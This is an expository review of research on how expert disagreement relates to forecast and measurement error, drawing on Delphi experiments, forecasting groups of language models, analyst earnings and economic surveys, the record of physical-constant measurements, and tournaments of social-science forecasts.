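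In the Zurich experiment, the geometric mean of the first answers was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%, and the ordinary mean was too high. Showing students the ordinary mean therefore pulled the consensus up towards the truth, which probably explains why the consensus error fell slightly. On questions where people's first answers are too high, the same feedback would have made the consensus less accurate.

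In *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) simulated participants who are drawn both to the group average and to their own first answers. They concluded that whether influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experimental datasets with 2,885 participants and also found that the effect varies. It depends jointly on how the first answers are distributed and how centralised the network of influence is.

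### Sackman's objection to Delphi

The harshest criticism of Delphi came from within RAND. After examining about 150 Delphi studies, Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, described the agreement among participants as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Participants learn the middle of the group's answers and move towards it when they answer again, and the organisers then present the result as expert agreement. Sackman also objected that the forecasts were rarely checked against independent evidence, and recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until experiments showed that it worked.

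The laboratory results support the part of this criticism that concerns agreement. The students in RAND's own experiments moved mainly because they were far from the median, and their spread shrank far more than their error. Final-round agreement in a Delphi study is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is accurate. The results give less support to the recommendation to abandon the method, since the median improved more often than it got worse. An organiser can keep that small gain and still publish the first-round spread, which at least reflects what people thought before they saw one another's answers.

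### Groups of language models

Language models let researchers study groups of identical forecasters, which isn't possible with people. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models worked in groups of three, made up of either one of each model or three copies of the same one. Each group member gave a probability, read the other two forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and then gave a second probability. In some groups all three members received the same background information, and in others each received a different part of it.

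The measure of error was log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower values are better.

| Group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
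| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Only the mixed groups improved, and the improvement was statistically significant only in those with shared information. Their improvement was about 4%, equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Even this result is fragile, because Schneider and Schramm made four comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

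The pattern is nonetheless consistent with copies of a model sharing most of their errors and so gaining little from seeing each other's forecasts. Pooling facts probably contributed little, because the background information didn't make the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate. Part of the gain could come from answering twice, since no group did so without seeing the other forecasts, but the copies also answered twice and did not improve. The study did not measure how much the forecasts converged, so it can't show whether they converged faster than their errors shrank.

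### From factual questions to long-range forecasts

The clearest causal evidence from these experiments is about agreement. In Zurich, the same questions appeared with and without feedback, in random order, and the students received no new facts between rounds, so seeing other people's answers was enough to make them converge. This doesn't show why experts in a real field have converged, because new data, discussion and an approaching date all affect them at once. Convergence isn't inevitable either, since participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament converged only to a limited extent despite months of argument.

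The experiments' findings about accuracy are harder to apply to forecasting. The answer to an almanac question already exists, so there is no common shock, and all of the error comes from things the participants don't know or misjudge. Somebody in the group may know these things, so pooling could in principle remove the error completely. But most of the error in a long-range forecast may come from events that nobody can foresee. In the earlier example of 20 experts forecasting 12 months ahead, common shocks accounted for 36 of the 36.8 points of squared consensus error, so even perfect sharing of information could have removed only the other 0.8.

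On the other hand, experts may have more to teach one another than students do. They can also look things up, and they have longer than 90 seconds. The laboratory results could therefore understate how much discussion lowers the part of the error that knowledge can reduce.

The 1969 forecasts come closest to the real task, but even they largely tested factual knowledge. A group that misjudges a month's traffic at Needles by a factor of eight does so because it doesn't know how many cars usually pass, not because something unforeseen happened.

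## Economic and earnings forecasts as the outcome date approaches

Professional forecasts of growth, inflation and company earnings are closer to the real task. Many experts forecast the same figure repeatedly before it is published, so researchers can later compare the experts' disagreement with their error at each horizon. But researchers don't control what information the forecasters see, so these records are better evidence of how much forecasts converge than of why.

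### Analysts and company earnings

In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Olivier Guedj and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, of the investment firm Capital Fund Management, compared stock analysts' forecasts with the annual earnings that companies announced between 1987 and 2004. They covered 1,663 US companies and 1,149 in the EU, Britain and Japan. On average, about 9 to 17 analysts followed each company, depending on the region.

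The analysts' consensus forecast was about 60% too high on average a year before the announcement, and still 10% too high a month before it. At the longest horizon, the consensus was no more accurate than assuming that earnings would stay the same.

Guedj and Bouchaud's ratio of error to disagreement varies more by region than the overall range of 3 to 10 mentioned earlier. It was about 7 in the EU, 10 for companies in the S&P index of large US firms, 20 in Britain and Japan, and 40 for all US companies. Some of this variation may come from how they averaged. Their error is a root mean square over companies, which gives large misses extra weight, but they describe disagreement as an average. If error and disagreement were both 1 at 99 companies and both 50 at one other, the root mean square error would be 5.1 and the average disagreement 1.5, giving a ratio of 3.4 even though the two are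 equal at every company. If such extreme cases are more common among small companies, they could explain part of the jump from 10 to 40.

Error and disagreement both fell as the announcement approached, but the error fell only weakly. Even the last forecasts typically missed by 100 to 200% of the predicted earnings. Guedj and Bouchaud give one ratio of error to disagreement for each group of companies, not one for each horizon. For the S&P companies, they put the error at five to ten times the disagreement both six and three months ahead, so the ratio could have doubled between those horizons and stayed within that range. The earnings data therefore show that the ratio was high, but not whether it rose.

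### Does the gap prove copying?

Guedj and Bouchaud argue that only copying can explain such a gap. They reason that if the information had been good enough to lead every analyst to the same number, that number would have been accurate. Since it wasn't, the information must have been ambiguous, and independent forecasts should have differed from each other about as much as they differed from the actual result.

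But information can be incomplete without being ambiguous. Analysts who read the same accounts and hear the same statements from management may make nearly the same estimate, and all be wrong because the company then loses a large customer. Even just before the announcement, when the financial year is over, its managers know things the analysts don't. Common shocks of this kind can produce any ratio, as in the model with 20 experts.

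In that model, a ratio of 10 requires common shocks with a standard deviation about ten times that of the private noise, which seems possible for analysts who share most of their sources. A ratio of 40 would require shocks 40 times as large as the noise, which is harder to believe unless the averaging accounts for much of the ratio.

The paper also contains some evidence that forecast errors have shared causes. Among 324 S&P companies, errors between 1990 and 2003 were correlated within sectors, particularly in finance. An unexpected event that affects a whole sector would produce this pattern, as would a misjudgment about the sector that many analysts share. Copying one another's forecasts for one bank would not by itself lead analysts to make the same mistake about other banks.

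Analysts may still be copying one another. Guedj and Bouchaud cite work by Hong, Kubik and Solomon, who found that analysts' behaviour differs with experience and that bold forecasts, those far from the consensus, tend to be better. This could be because cautious analysts hold back some of what they know, but it could also be because analysts with better information are more willing to stand out.

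### Telling copying from shared information

Driver, Trapani and Urga note that economists have explained correlated forecasts both by herding and by private information that forecasters partly share. The ratio cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the direction of the errors can help.

Suppose an analyst sees a consensus of 60 and, given that and everything else they know, correctly believes the outcome is normally distributed with a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 6. If they report 64, their forecast will be too high half the time. That falls to 37% if they play safe by reporting 62, closer to the consensus, and rises to 63% if they report 66 to stand out.

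If well under half of the forecasts above the consensus turn out too high, this suggests that analysts are copying one another. A share well above half suggests that they are exaggerating their differences. Exaggeration makes individual forecasts less accurate, but it can still produce a reassuringly low error-to-disagreement ratio because it widens disagreement.

The evaluator should average two shares: how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high, and how often forecasts below it turn out too low. Shared optimism makes all the forecasts too high, which raises the first share and lowers the second. Common shocks also push the shares in opposite directions, so averaging reduces both effects. The evaluator should use only forecasts by people who had already seen the consensus. Someone who hasn't seen it will appear to exaggerate, because the consensus contains information that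 their forecast leaves out.

An analyst who moves towards the consensus only as far as other analysts' information justifies will pass this test. The analyst is learning from the others, which should make the forecast more accurate.

### US growth and inflation by horizon

The ratio can be calculated at each horizon for economic surveys. A 2015 draft of Lahiri and colleagues' paper gives the root mean square errors of the consensus and of a typical forecaster in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1992 to 2013. Disagreement is the square root of the difference between the squares of these two errors, by the identity for squared errors. The table shows the results in percentage points. Growth refers to real gross domestic product (GDP), and inflation to the GDP deflator, a broad price index.

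| Quarters to end of target year | Growth: consensus error | Growth: disagreement | Growth: ratio | Inflation: consensus error | Inflation: disagreement | Inflation: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7½ | 1.69 | 0.42 | 4.0 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 4½ | 1.19 | 0.37 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| 2½ | 0.48 | 0.21 | 2.3 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 1½ | 0.37 | 0.09 | 4.1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| ½ | 0.29 | 0.04 | 7.0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2.4 |

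In this survey, disagreement among forecasters shrank faster than their error only in the last two quarters. Over the first five quarters, the error in growth forecasts shrank by 71% and disagreement by only 50%. Over the last two, disagreement shrank by 80% and the error by 39%. Inflation forecasts followed a similar but milder pattern.

The published errors are rounded to three decimals, which alone means the final growth ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 8.5. But the rise does not depend on rounding or on how Lahiri and colleagues handled missing answers. They filled the gaps with estimates, then repeated the analysis with 21 artificial forecasters representing the lowest answer, the highest answer and evenly spaced percentiles in between. The results of the repeat analysis imply ratios of 5.1, 1.9 and 4.4 for growth and 2.0, 1.2 and 3.2 for inflation at 7½, 2½ and ½ quarters.

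The timing of the data is a plausible explanation. When forecasters answer the last survey in mid-November, they already have official estimates for three of the four quarters. This leaves them little to disagree about, but a surprise in the fourth quarter or a revision to the earlier ones will make all their forecasts miss.

In a monthly survey, disagreement shrank proportionally faster than the consensus error for growth in the final months of the year, but more slowly for inflation. *Why do forecasters disagree* (Patton and Timmermann, 2010) examined forecasts of US growth and consumer price inflation for each year from 1991 to 2008, with an average of 26 respondents. Between three months and one month before the end of the year, disagreement about growth fell from 0.13 to 0.07 points while the consensus error fell only from 0.34 to 0.30, so the ratio of error to disagreement rose from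 about 2.7 to 4.2. For inflation, disagreement fell from 0.11 to 0.08 and the error from 0.19 to 0.08, so the ratio dropped from about 1.8 to 1.1.

Part of the difference may come from how statistical offices publish the two figures. Patton and Timmermann compared the forecasts with revised data, so revisions to GDP after the end of the year count as errors that no forecaster could have avoided. Consumer price figures come out every month and are revised little, so by December forecasters have almost nothing left to learn about the year's inflation. The deflator, which the other survey uses, comes out quarterly along with GDP.

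### Why the economists converged

Disagreement about growth in the monthly survey fell only slightly, from 0.42 points 24 months before the outcome date to 0.38 points at 12 months, and then fell quickly. Patton and Timmermann used this pattern to work out why the forecasters disagreed.

Patton and Timmermann found that forecasters disagreed most at long horizons. They concluded that the forecasters held different beliefs about long-run growth and inflation, or used different models of them. If the disagreement had come mainly from seeing different data, it would have been smallest at long horizons, because news about the economy loses its value quickly. With numbers similar to their estimates, less than a third of a current signal carries over after 24 months.

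In their model, each forecaster averages a forecast from current data with a personal belief about the long-run level. Forecasters give the data more weight as the date approaches, because data-based forecasts become more accurate. For inflation, the estimated weight on the data reaches 95.0% three months before the date and 99.1% one month before. Forecasters come to agree because they rely less on their own long-run beliefs and more on data that are much the same for all of them. Differences in long-run beliefs were statistically significant for both growth and inflation, while differences in private data were not.

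The model fits the growth forecasts well without assuming that forecasters copy each other, so copying isn't needed to explain them. Copying may still have happened, since respondents could see the previous month's answers. But they tended to keep their relative positions. At horizons of up to a year, growth forecasters in the most optimistic third were in that third again the following year 63% of the time, compared with 33% if positions had been random. This rules out wholesale copying but not partial copying, because forecasters who each moved halfway towards the consensus would keep their ranking.

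At horizons of less than four months, forecasters disagreed about inflation more than the model predicts. Adding copying to the model would widen this gap, because copying reduces disagreement. Possible causes of the extra disagreement are exaggeration and differences in forecasters' objectives, since some may mind an underestimate more than an overestimate. Patton and Timmermann cite earlier work in which such differences in objectives explained some of the disagreement about US inflation.

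### Stated uncertainty lags behind

Disagreement of 0.04 points would be far too narrow a margin of error for growth, but the forecasters did not claim such precision. Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, compared the probabilities that respondents to the US survey gave for growth and inflation with how far their forecasts missed. The paper appeared in a journal in 2014 as *Forecast uncertainty—ex Ante and ex Post*. The table shows results for 1983 to 2010, with coverage measured for 90% intervals centred on each respondent's point forecast.

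| Quarters to end of target year | Growth: stated standard deviation | Growth: consensus error | Growth: coverage | Inflation: stated standard deviation | Inflation: consensus error | Inflation: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7½ | 1.01 | 1.61 | 61% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 71% |
| 4½ | 0.88 | 1.15 | 64% | 0.78 | 0.56 | 80% |
| 3½ | 0.83 | 0.86 | 77% | 0.73 | 0.36 | 88% |
| 2½ | 0.76 | 0.53 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 95% |
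| ½ | 0.46 | 0.28 | 95% | 0.48 | 0.19 | 96% |

At horizons of more than a year, the forecasters were too confident. Their 90% intervals contained only 61 to 64% of growth outcomes and 71 to 80% of inflation outcomes at the horizons in the table. The inflation intervals were too narrow even though the average stated uncertainty was at least as large as the consensus error. This is possible because coverage is calculated from individual forecasts, which miss by more than the consensus does, and because many people's intervals can be too narrow even when the average uncertainty is large enough.

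Within the target year, the forecasters moved towards underconfidence, most clearly in the last survey, where their 50% intervals contained 78% of growth outcomes and 90% of inflation outcomes. However, this result depends on centring the intervals on respondents' point forecasts, which often differ from the means of their own probability distributions and tend to be more accurate. When the intervals were centred on the means instead, the 50% intervals contained 53% of outcomes for both growth and inflation, about the right share, and the 90% intervals contained 81% for growth and 86% for inflation.

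Clements suggests that forecasters may not appreciate how much of a year's growth is settled early. Annual growth compares the average level of output over four quarters with the average over the previous four. Growth in the first quarter of the target year raises the level in all four quarters, so it has a weight of 1. Growth in the second, third and fourth quarters has weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Growth in the last three quarters of the previous year also counts, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

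If quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the remaining standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the quarters still unknown. That square root is 1.66 when all seven quarters are unknown and 0.25, or 15% of the starting value, when only the last one is. The actual errors followed a similar pattern, falling to roughly a fifth of their starting values, while stated uncertainty fell only to about half of its starting value.

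Forecasters were overconfident about growth even before the financial crisis. Without the surveys from 2007 onwards, the consensus error at the longest horizon drops from 1.61 to 1.26 points, which is still larger than the stated uncertainty of 1.03. Among 23 respondents with enough forecasts to compare, Clements found little sign that those who stated less uncertainty made smaller errors. For inflation at long horizons, they sometimes made larger ones.

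Clements later found, in *Model and survey estimates of the term structure of US macroeconomic uncertainty*, that statistical models gave more realistic estimates of uncertainty than the survey respondents, whose stated uncertainty tended to be too high. In the euro area, by contrast, Huang found that forecasters' stated uncertainty was below realised uncertainty at both short and long horizons, for growth, inflation and unemployment. The US survey's finding of too little confidence near the outcome date is therefore not a general rule.

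### When distant forecasts agree

Disagreement can also be low long before the date. *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, a working draft by Binder, McElroy and Sheng, examined forecasts one, two and five years ahead from the European Central Bank's survey of about 60 forecasters. Average stated uncertainty nearly always rose with the horizon, but disagreement sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes showed no consistent pattern.

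In the third quarter of 2009, for example, the standard deviation of growth forecasts was about 0.8 points for one year ahead but under 0.3 for five years ahead. Most forecasters expected growth to return to about 1.8% in the long run. They could agree on that figure without knowing much about growth in any particular year.

Stated uncertainty and disagreement also behave differently across horizons. Binder and colleagues tried to predict each measure's five-year figures from its one-year and two-year figures. For growth, the shorter-horizon figures explained 85% of the variation over time in five-year uncertainty but only 5% of the variation in five-year disagreement, so near-term disagreement was a poor guide to disagreement five years out.

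Forecasters' stated uncertainty can also be a poor guide to their errors. In the last quarter of 2008, the mean forecast for euro-area growth a year ahead was 1.2%, and the outcome was −5.5%. The forecasters' average stated variance was 0.3, or a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so the mean forecast missed by about 12 standard deviations. Stated uncertainty rose only once the recession was well under way, and it stayed high after the errors had shrunk.

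### Controlling for difficulty

In the earnings data, errors tended to be larger when forecasters disagreed more, despite the large gap between error and disagreement. For S&P companies, Guedj and Bouchaud found a correlation of 0.46 between disagreement and the absolute consensus error, so disagreement accounted for about 21% of the variation in error. They concluded that disagreement gives some indication of how wrong the forecasts are.

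That correlation pools all companies, years and horizons. Some sectors are harder to forecast, and disagreement and error both fell as the announcement approached and over the period studied. Disagreement could therefore track error because both are higher for volatile companies, in bad years and at long horizons. A reader who already knows how volatile the company is, how bad the year is and how long the horizon is may learn little more about the likely error from disagreement.

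Researchers can estimate how much of the pattern comes from difficulty alone by using a forecast made without the experts. In October 2026, Ramdowar did this for the seven AI advisors described earlier, using a forecast of no price change. After subtracting that forecast's error from the advisors' error, Ramdowar found that little of the pattern remained. The difference in the remaining error between the quarter of cases with the most disagreement and the quarter with the least was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 0.7.

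The assets' past volatility explains much of the link between the advisors' disagreement and their errors. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.69 with volatility over the previous 60 trading days. The average error was 8.0 points for the least volatile quarter of assets, compared with 10.3 for the quarter on which the advisors agreed most. Among assets of similar volatility, errors were not clearly larger when the advisors disagreed more.

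Ramdowar, who founded the company behind the platform, reports that the advisors did no better overall than the no-change forecast. Their average error was 15.2 points, compared with 15.0 for no change. This comparison could show little about their skill, because their median forecast was a price change of only about 3%, and a forecast close to zero must have nearly the same error as a forecast of zero. The test is also limited because all seven advisors ran on versions of Google's Gemini model, and volatility's advantage over disagreement disappears without the earliest of the four periods.

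Dividing disagreement by volatility made the selection worse. The quarter of cases with the lowest ratios had an average error of 18.5 points, higher than the average for all the assets. A very volatile asset can have a low ratio just because its volatility is large.

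## Scientific estimates and predictions checked against later data

Economic forecasts can miss because something unexpected happens before the outcome date, whereas the mass of the electron stays the same however long physicists take to measure it. Physicists also state the uncertainty of their measurements, usually as an *error bar* that extends one standard deviation either side of the measured value. A later, much more precise measurement of the same quantity shows how far off the old value was and whether its error bar was wide enough.

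### Old values and new ones

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, made this comparison for the fundamental constants of physics. They checked old measurements and old recommended values against later, much more precise ones. Constants come in different units, so comparisons of this kind need a common scale, the *normalised deviation*:

normalised deviation = (new value − old value) / old stated standard deviation

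*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) gives the electron's mass as an example. The recommended value in 1961 was 0.510976 MeV/c², with a stated standard deviation of 0.000007. By 1990 it was 0.510999. Dividing the change of 0.000023 by the 1961 standard deviation gives a normalised deviation of 3.3.

If errors are normally distributed with the stated standard deviation, and the new value is practically exact, the normalised deviation will exceed 1 in either direction in 32% of cases, 2 in 4.6% and 3 in 0.3%. A deviation as large as the electron's should occur about once in 1,000 cases.

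A 98% interval extends about 2.3 standard deviations either side of the old value, and 2% of new values should fall outside it. Henrion and Fischhoff called the actual share the *surprise index*. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports values from about 10% to 40%. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported an overlapping range, 20% to 50%, for people answering general-knowledge questions.

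Laboratories sometimes agreed on values that later measurements contradicted. In a 2002 reprint of their paper, Henrion and Fischhoff give the example of a parameter that describes how far certain particle decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. The six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but the more accurate ones made since then differ from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 likewise converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. The blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* recounts that some physicists proposed that the speed of light was changing.

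### The Planck constant since 1973

CODATA, an international committee, periodically combines the best measurements of physical constants into a set of recommended values. Its recommended value for the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, has moved outside its previous error bar even as the error bar shrank.

| Year | Value (10⁻³⁴ joule seconds) | Stated standard deviation (parts per million) | Change, in previous standard deviations |
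|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 6.626176 | 5.4 | |
| 1986 | 6.6260755 | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 2019 | 6.62607015 | none (exact by definition) | 1.3 |

Between 1973 and 1986, the recommended value of the Planck constant fell by 15.2 parts per million, and its stated uncertainty shrank by a factor of nine. The 1986 value was outside a 98% interval around the 1973 value, which would have extended 12.6 parts per million either way.

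*The 1986 CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Cohen and Taylor, 1987) compares the two sets for eight quantities. Six of them moved by more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations. All six depended on the same conversion between the volt that laboratories maintained and the official volt, and that conversion had been wrong by 7.8 parts per million, so the six failures were not independent. A surprise index calculated from a list of related constants therefore rests on fewer independent tests than there are constants on the list.

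The large change happened because Cohen and Taylor had dropped two measurements in 1973 that seemed to conflict with the rest of the data. Dropping them made the remaining data agree better but made the recommended values less accurate. Cohen and Taylor later wrote that keeping the two measurements would have avoided the large change, and that the conflict was fairly mild in retrospect.

Cohen and Taylor also predicted that the 1986 values would not move as far relative to their error bars. They were right about the Planck constant. Its 1986 value was 1.3 standard deviations from the current defined value, which the Particle Data Group lists in *Physical Constants* (2025).

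### Particles, populations and energy

Shlyakhter extended the comparison to properties of elementary particles (79 pairs of old and new values), magnetic moments of atomic nuclei (185 pairs) and the strength with which nuclei scatter neutrons (76 pairs). The comparison included only pairs in which the new error bar was at most a quarter as wide as the old one, so errors in the new value raise the expected share of deviations beyond 2 only from 4.6% to about 5.2%. Shlyakhter also excluded deviations of 10 or more to keep out blunders.

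Even so, 15 to 30% of the deviations were beyond 2. About 5% were beyond 4, where about 1 in 16,000 would be expected under a normal distribution.

Measurements can become much more accurate without their error bars becoming more reliable. In a chapter from the same year, *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter followed successive measurements of the free neutron's lifetime. The errors shrank over the years, but physicists narrowed their error bars about as fast, so the normalised deviations did not shrink, and many were beyond 2.

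The same method works for projections that come with a range. Shlyakhter examined United Nations projections, made in the early 1970s, that gave low, medium and high figures for each country's population in 1985. The ranges had no stated probability, so Shlyakhter assumed that each had a 68% chance of containing the outcome, which makes half the range equal to one standard deviation. If the demographers had meant 95%, they would look even more overconfident.

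Large misses were much more common than expected under a normal distribution, though slightly less so for industrialised countries. Excluding extreme cases matters more here than for physics. Shlyakhter kept 133 of the 164 countries in the chapter and 114 in the article. Some of the excluded misses came from unexpected migration or from governments misreporting their populations for political reasons, but those errors would also have affected anyone using the projections.

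In 1983, 1985 and 1987, the US Department of Energy published projections for 1990, with 544 figures in total for energy production and use in different parts of the economy. The 1987 projections were somewhat more accurate than those from 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, and the normalised deviations had almost the same distribution in all three sets. The forecasters were therefore about as overconfident three years ahead as seven years ahead. Respondents to the US economic survey, by contrast, became less overconfident as the outcome date approached.

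Shlyakhter excluded 144 of the 544 figures as extreme misses, so the results probably understate the problem. But all the projections concern one country in one year, so they are far from independent tests.

### A distribution with heavier tails

If all forecasters understated their uncertainty by the same factor, their normalised deviations would still follow a normal distribution, but a wider one. Shlyakhter reports that a wider normal distribution fitted the physics data very poorly, because it can't match both the many small deviations and the few very large ones.

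In Shlyakhter's model, each error follows a normal distribution whose true standard deviation is *t* times the stated one. The factor *t*, which measures the understatement, varies from case to case but is never below 1. Its values follow the right half of a bell curve that peaks at 1 and has width *u*. When *u* is 0, every error bar is right and the deviations are normal. As *u* grows, more error bars are several times too narrow, which produces *heavy tails*, meaning that large deviations are much more frequent than under a normal distribution.

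A *u* of about 1 fitted measurements, and a *u* of about 3 fitted population and energy projections. The table shows what these values imply. The figures for 95% intervals when *u* is 3 are calculated from the model's formula.

| | *u* | Share of deviations beyond 2 | Standard deviations needed for a 95% interval | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0 | 4.6% | 1.96 | 1 |
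| Physical measurements | 1 | about 25% | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Population and energy projections | 3 | almost 50% | about 8.1 | 4.1 |

With a *u* of 3, the low-to-high ranges would contain only about 30% of outcomes instead of the assumed 68%.

Shlyakhter corrects stated intervals by widening them with a safety factor estimated from past errors in similar work. For the electron's mass in 1961, a conventional 95% interval extended 0.000014 on either side of the estimate and missed the later value, which was 0.000023 from the estimate. The corrected interval would have extended 0.000027 on either side and contained the later value.

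The correction needs a record of comparable past cases, and it assumes that future experts will be as overconfident as past ones. It can also only widen intervals, because *t* can't fall below 1. Wider intervals would worsen calibration for economists who are already underconfident late in the year, or for weather forecasters, whose rain probabilities Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite as well calibrated. The two researchers suggest that future versions of the correction let *t* fall below 1.

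### Disagreement among 41,000 measurements

Shlyakhter's physics comparisons covered only a few hundred pairs. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. Bailey compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity, rather than waiting for a more precise value, and divided each difference by the pair's combined standard deviation, √(u₁² + u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the stated standard deviations.

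| Type of measurement | Pairs differing by more than 2 | Pairs differing by more than 5 | Standard deviations needed to cover 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

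In nuclear physics, particle physics and medicine, the number of standard deviations needed to cover 95% of pairs is close to Shlyakhter's 3.8. But Bailey found that very large disagreements are more common than Shlyakhter's model allows. The best fit was a Student-t distribution, whose tails shrink more slowly than exponential ones. Bailey notes that earlier studies finding exponential tails had excluded some measurements, as Shlyakhter did with deviations of 10 or more.

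Old, careless work does not explain the pattern, since the laboratory comparisons had the heaviest tails and 93% of those data were less than 16 years old. Important quantities did no better, as the fundamental constants had the second-heaviest tails. This is partly due to the gravitational constant, whose measured values differ from one another by far more than their stated uncertainties allow, as Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019) discuss in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*. That disagreement makes it obvious that something is wrong, whereas no such disagreement revealed the error in the speed-of-light measurements of the 1930s.

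When six leading national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass, their results had far lighter tails. These laboratories share methods and compare results regularly. Bailey warns that consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy, because laboratories that use the same method also share its faults. The same six laboratories' results had heavy tails in chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in salmon.

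### Why the error bars were too narrow

The most direct explanation is unknown systematic error, which shifts all of an experiment's readings in the same direction. Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, and an unnoticed fault adds 3 to every reading. The average of 100 readings has a random error of about 1, so a physicist who reports only that as the uncertainty will miss the true value by about three reported standard deviations. With 10,000 readings the average is slightly more accurate, but the random error falls to 0.1, so the miss grows to about 30 reported standard deviations.

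Such faults can be very hard to find. In 1996, a German national laboratory measured the gravitational constant and got a result 50 standard deviations from the accepted value. It took eight years to trace the cause to a wrong assumption about one component. At the LEP particle collider, nobody considered for the first five years that stray currents from electric trains were disturbing the magnets and so affecting the measured mass of a particle.

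Another explanation is that researchers stop looking for errors once a result matches earlier ones. Suppose the true value is 100 and the accepted value is 96. A new apparatus has two faults, one adding 5 and the other subtracting 4, so the first result is 101. Because this conflicts with the accepted value, the researchers look for a mistake and correct the first fault. The result is now 96, so they stop. The correction was valid, but their error has grown from 1 to 4, and the literature now contains another measurement that agrees with the wrong value.

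Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agreed better than those published far apart, which fits this account. Shared methods could also produce this pattern, and medical measurements did not show it. Stopping early can't be the main source of the large disagreements, because the heaviest tails of all were in the laboratory comparisons, where nobody knew the expected answer. Stopping early mostly hides errors by making results agree more closely than their accuracy justifies, as forecasts do when analysts move towards the consensus.

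The third possibility is that the samples are unrepresentative. If scientists remeasure a quantity mainly when they suspect that its value is wrong, a study of remeasured quantities will find too many failures. This must happen sometimes, but there is little sign that it explains the results. Quantities with at least ten measurements, which should include more disputed ones, had tails about as heavy as the rest of Bailey's data. Selective publication is not a good explanation either, because journals would have to reject millions of studies to get one false disagreement of five standard deviations from normally distributed errors.

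For a lawsuit, lawyers ordered repeats of about 200 soil measurements around a former uranium plant in Fernald, Ohio, to check their credibility, not because scientists found the values interesting. The deviations between the first and repeat measurements resembled those in nuclear physics. But Shlyakhter divided them by the first measurement's standard deviation alone. If the repeats were only as precise as the originals, about 16% of deviations would be more than 2 standard deviations even with accurate error bars, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the others.

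### How an error bar differs from a forecast interval

A physicist's error bar has to allow only for faults in the measurement, but a forecaster's interval also has to allow for common shocks. A field that learned to find all its systematic errors could therefore still make poor forecasts. The gap between a *u* of 1 for measurements and 3 for projections is consistent with this difference, but it depends partly on reading the projections' ranges as 68% intervals. The forecasters may have meant them as alternative scenarios with no particular probability.

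An error bar may also leave out some of a physicist's doubts, because it usually combines the sources of error that the physicist has identified and can estimate, and the physicist may privately suspect others. Adding a generous allowance for unknown errors can make error bars so wide that they hide a real conflict between a measurement and a theory. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) describes the choice as a dilemma between safety and precision. A forecaster who states a 90% interval can't justify leaving out unknown errors, because the interval is supposed to cover all the reasons the forecast might be wrong.

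The check is also less certain in physics. A forecast of next year's population can be checked against a census, but physicists can check a measurement only against another one, which may contain the same mistake. Bailey therefore treats the historical record as a lower limit on how often large errors occur.

### Social scientists forecast social change

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested researchers on forecasts in their own fields. In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received about three years of monthly US data on up to 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. They forecast each chosen measure for the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams, some of them new, used more recent data to forecast the next six months.

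The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of three simple statistical models. One used the historical average, one extended a straight-line trend, and one was a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like past ones. In the first tournament, the social scientists were significantly more accurate than all three models on only one of the 12 measures, which was how strongly people say they associate careers with gender. In the second, they beat all three on five measures, all concerning racial or gender bias. On political polarisation, the straight-line trend had about half the social scientists' error.

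The organisers also gave the first tournament's data to 802 members of the public. The social scientists were significantly more accurate on four measures and no better on the other eight.

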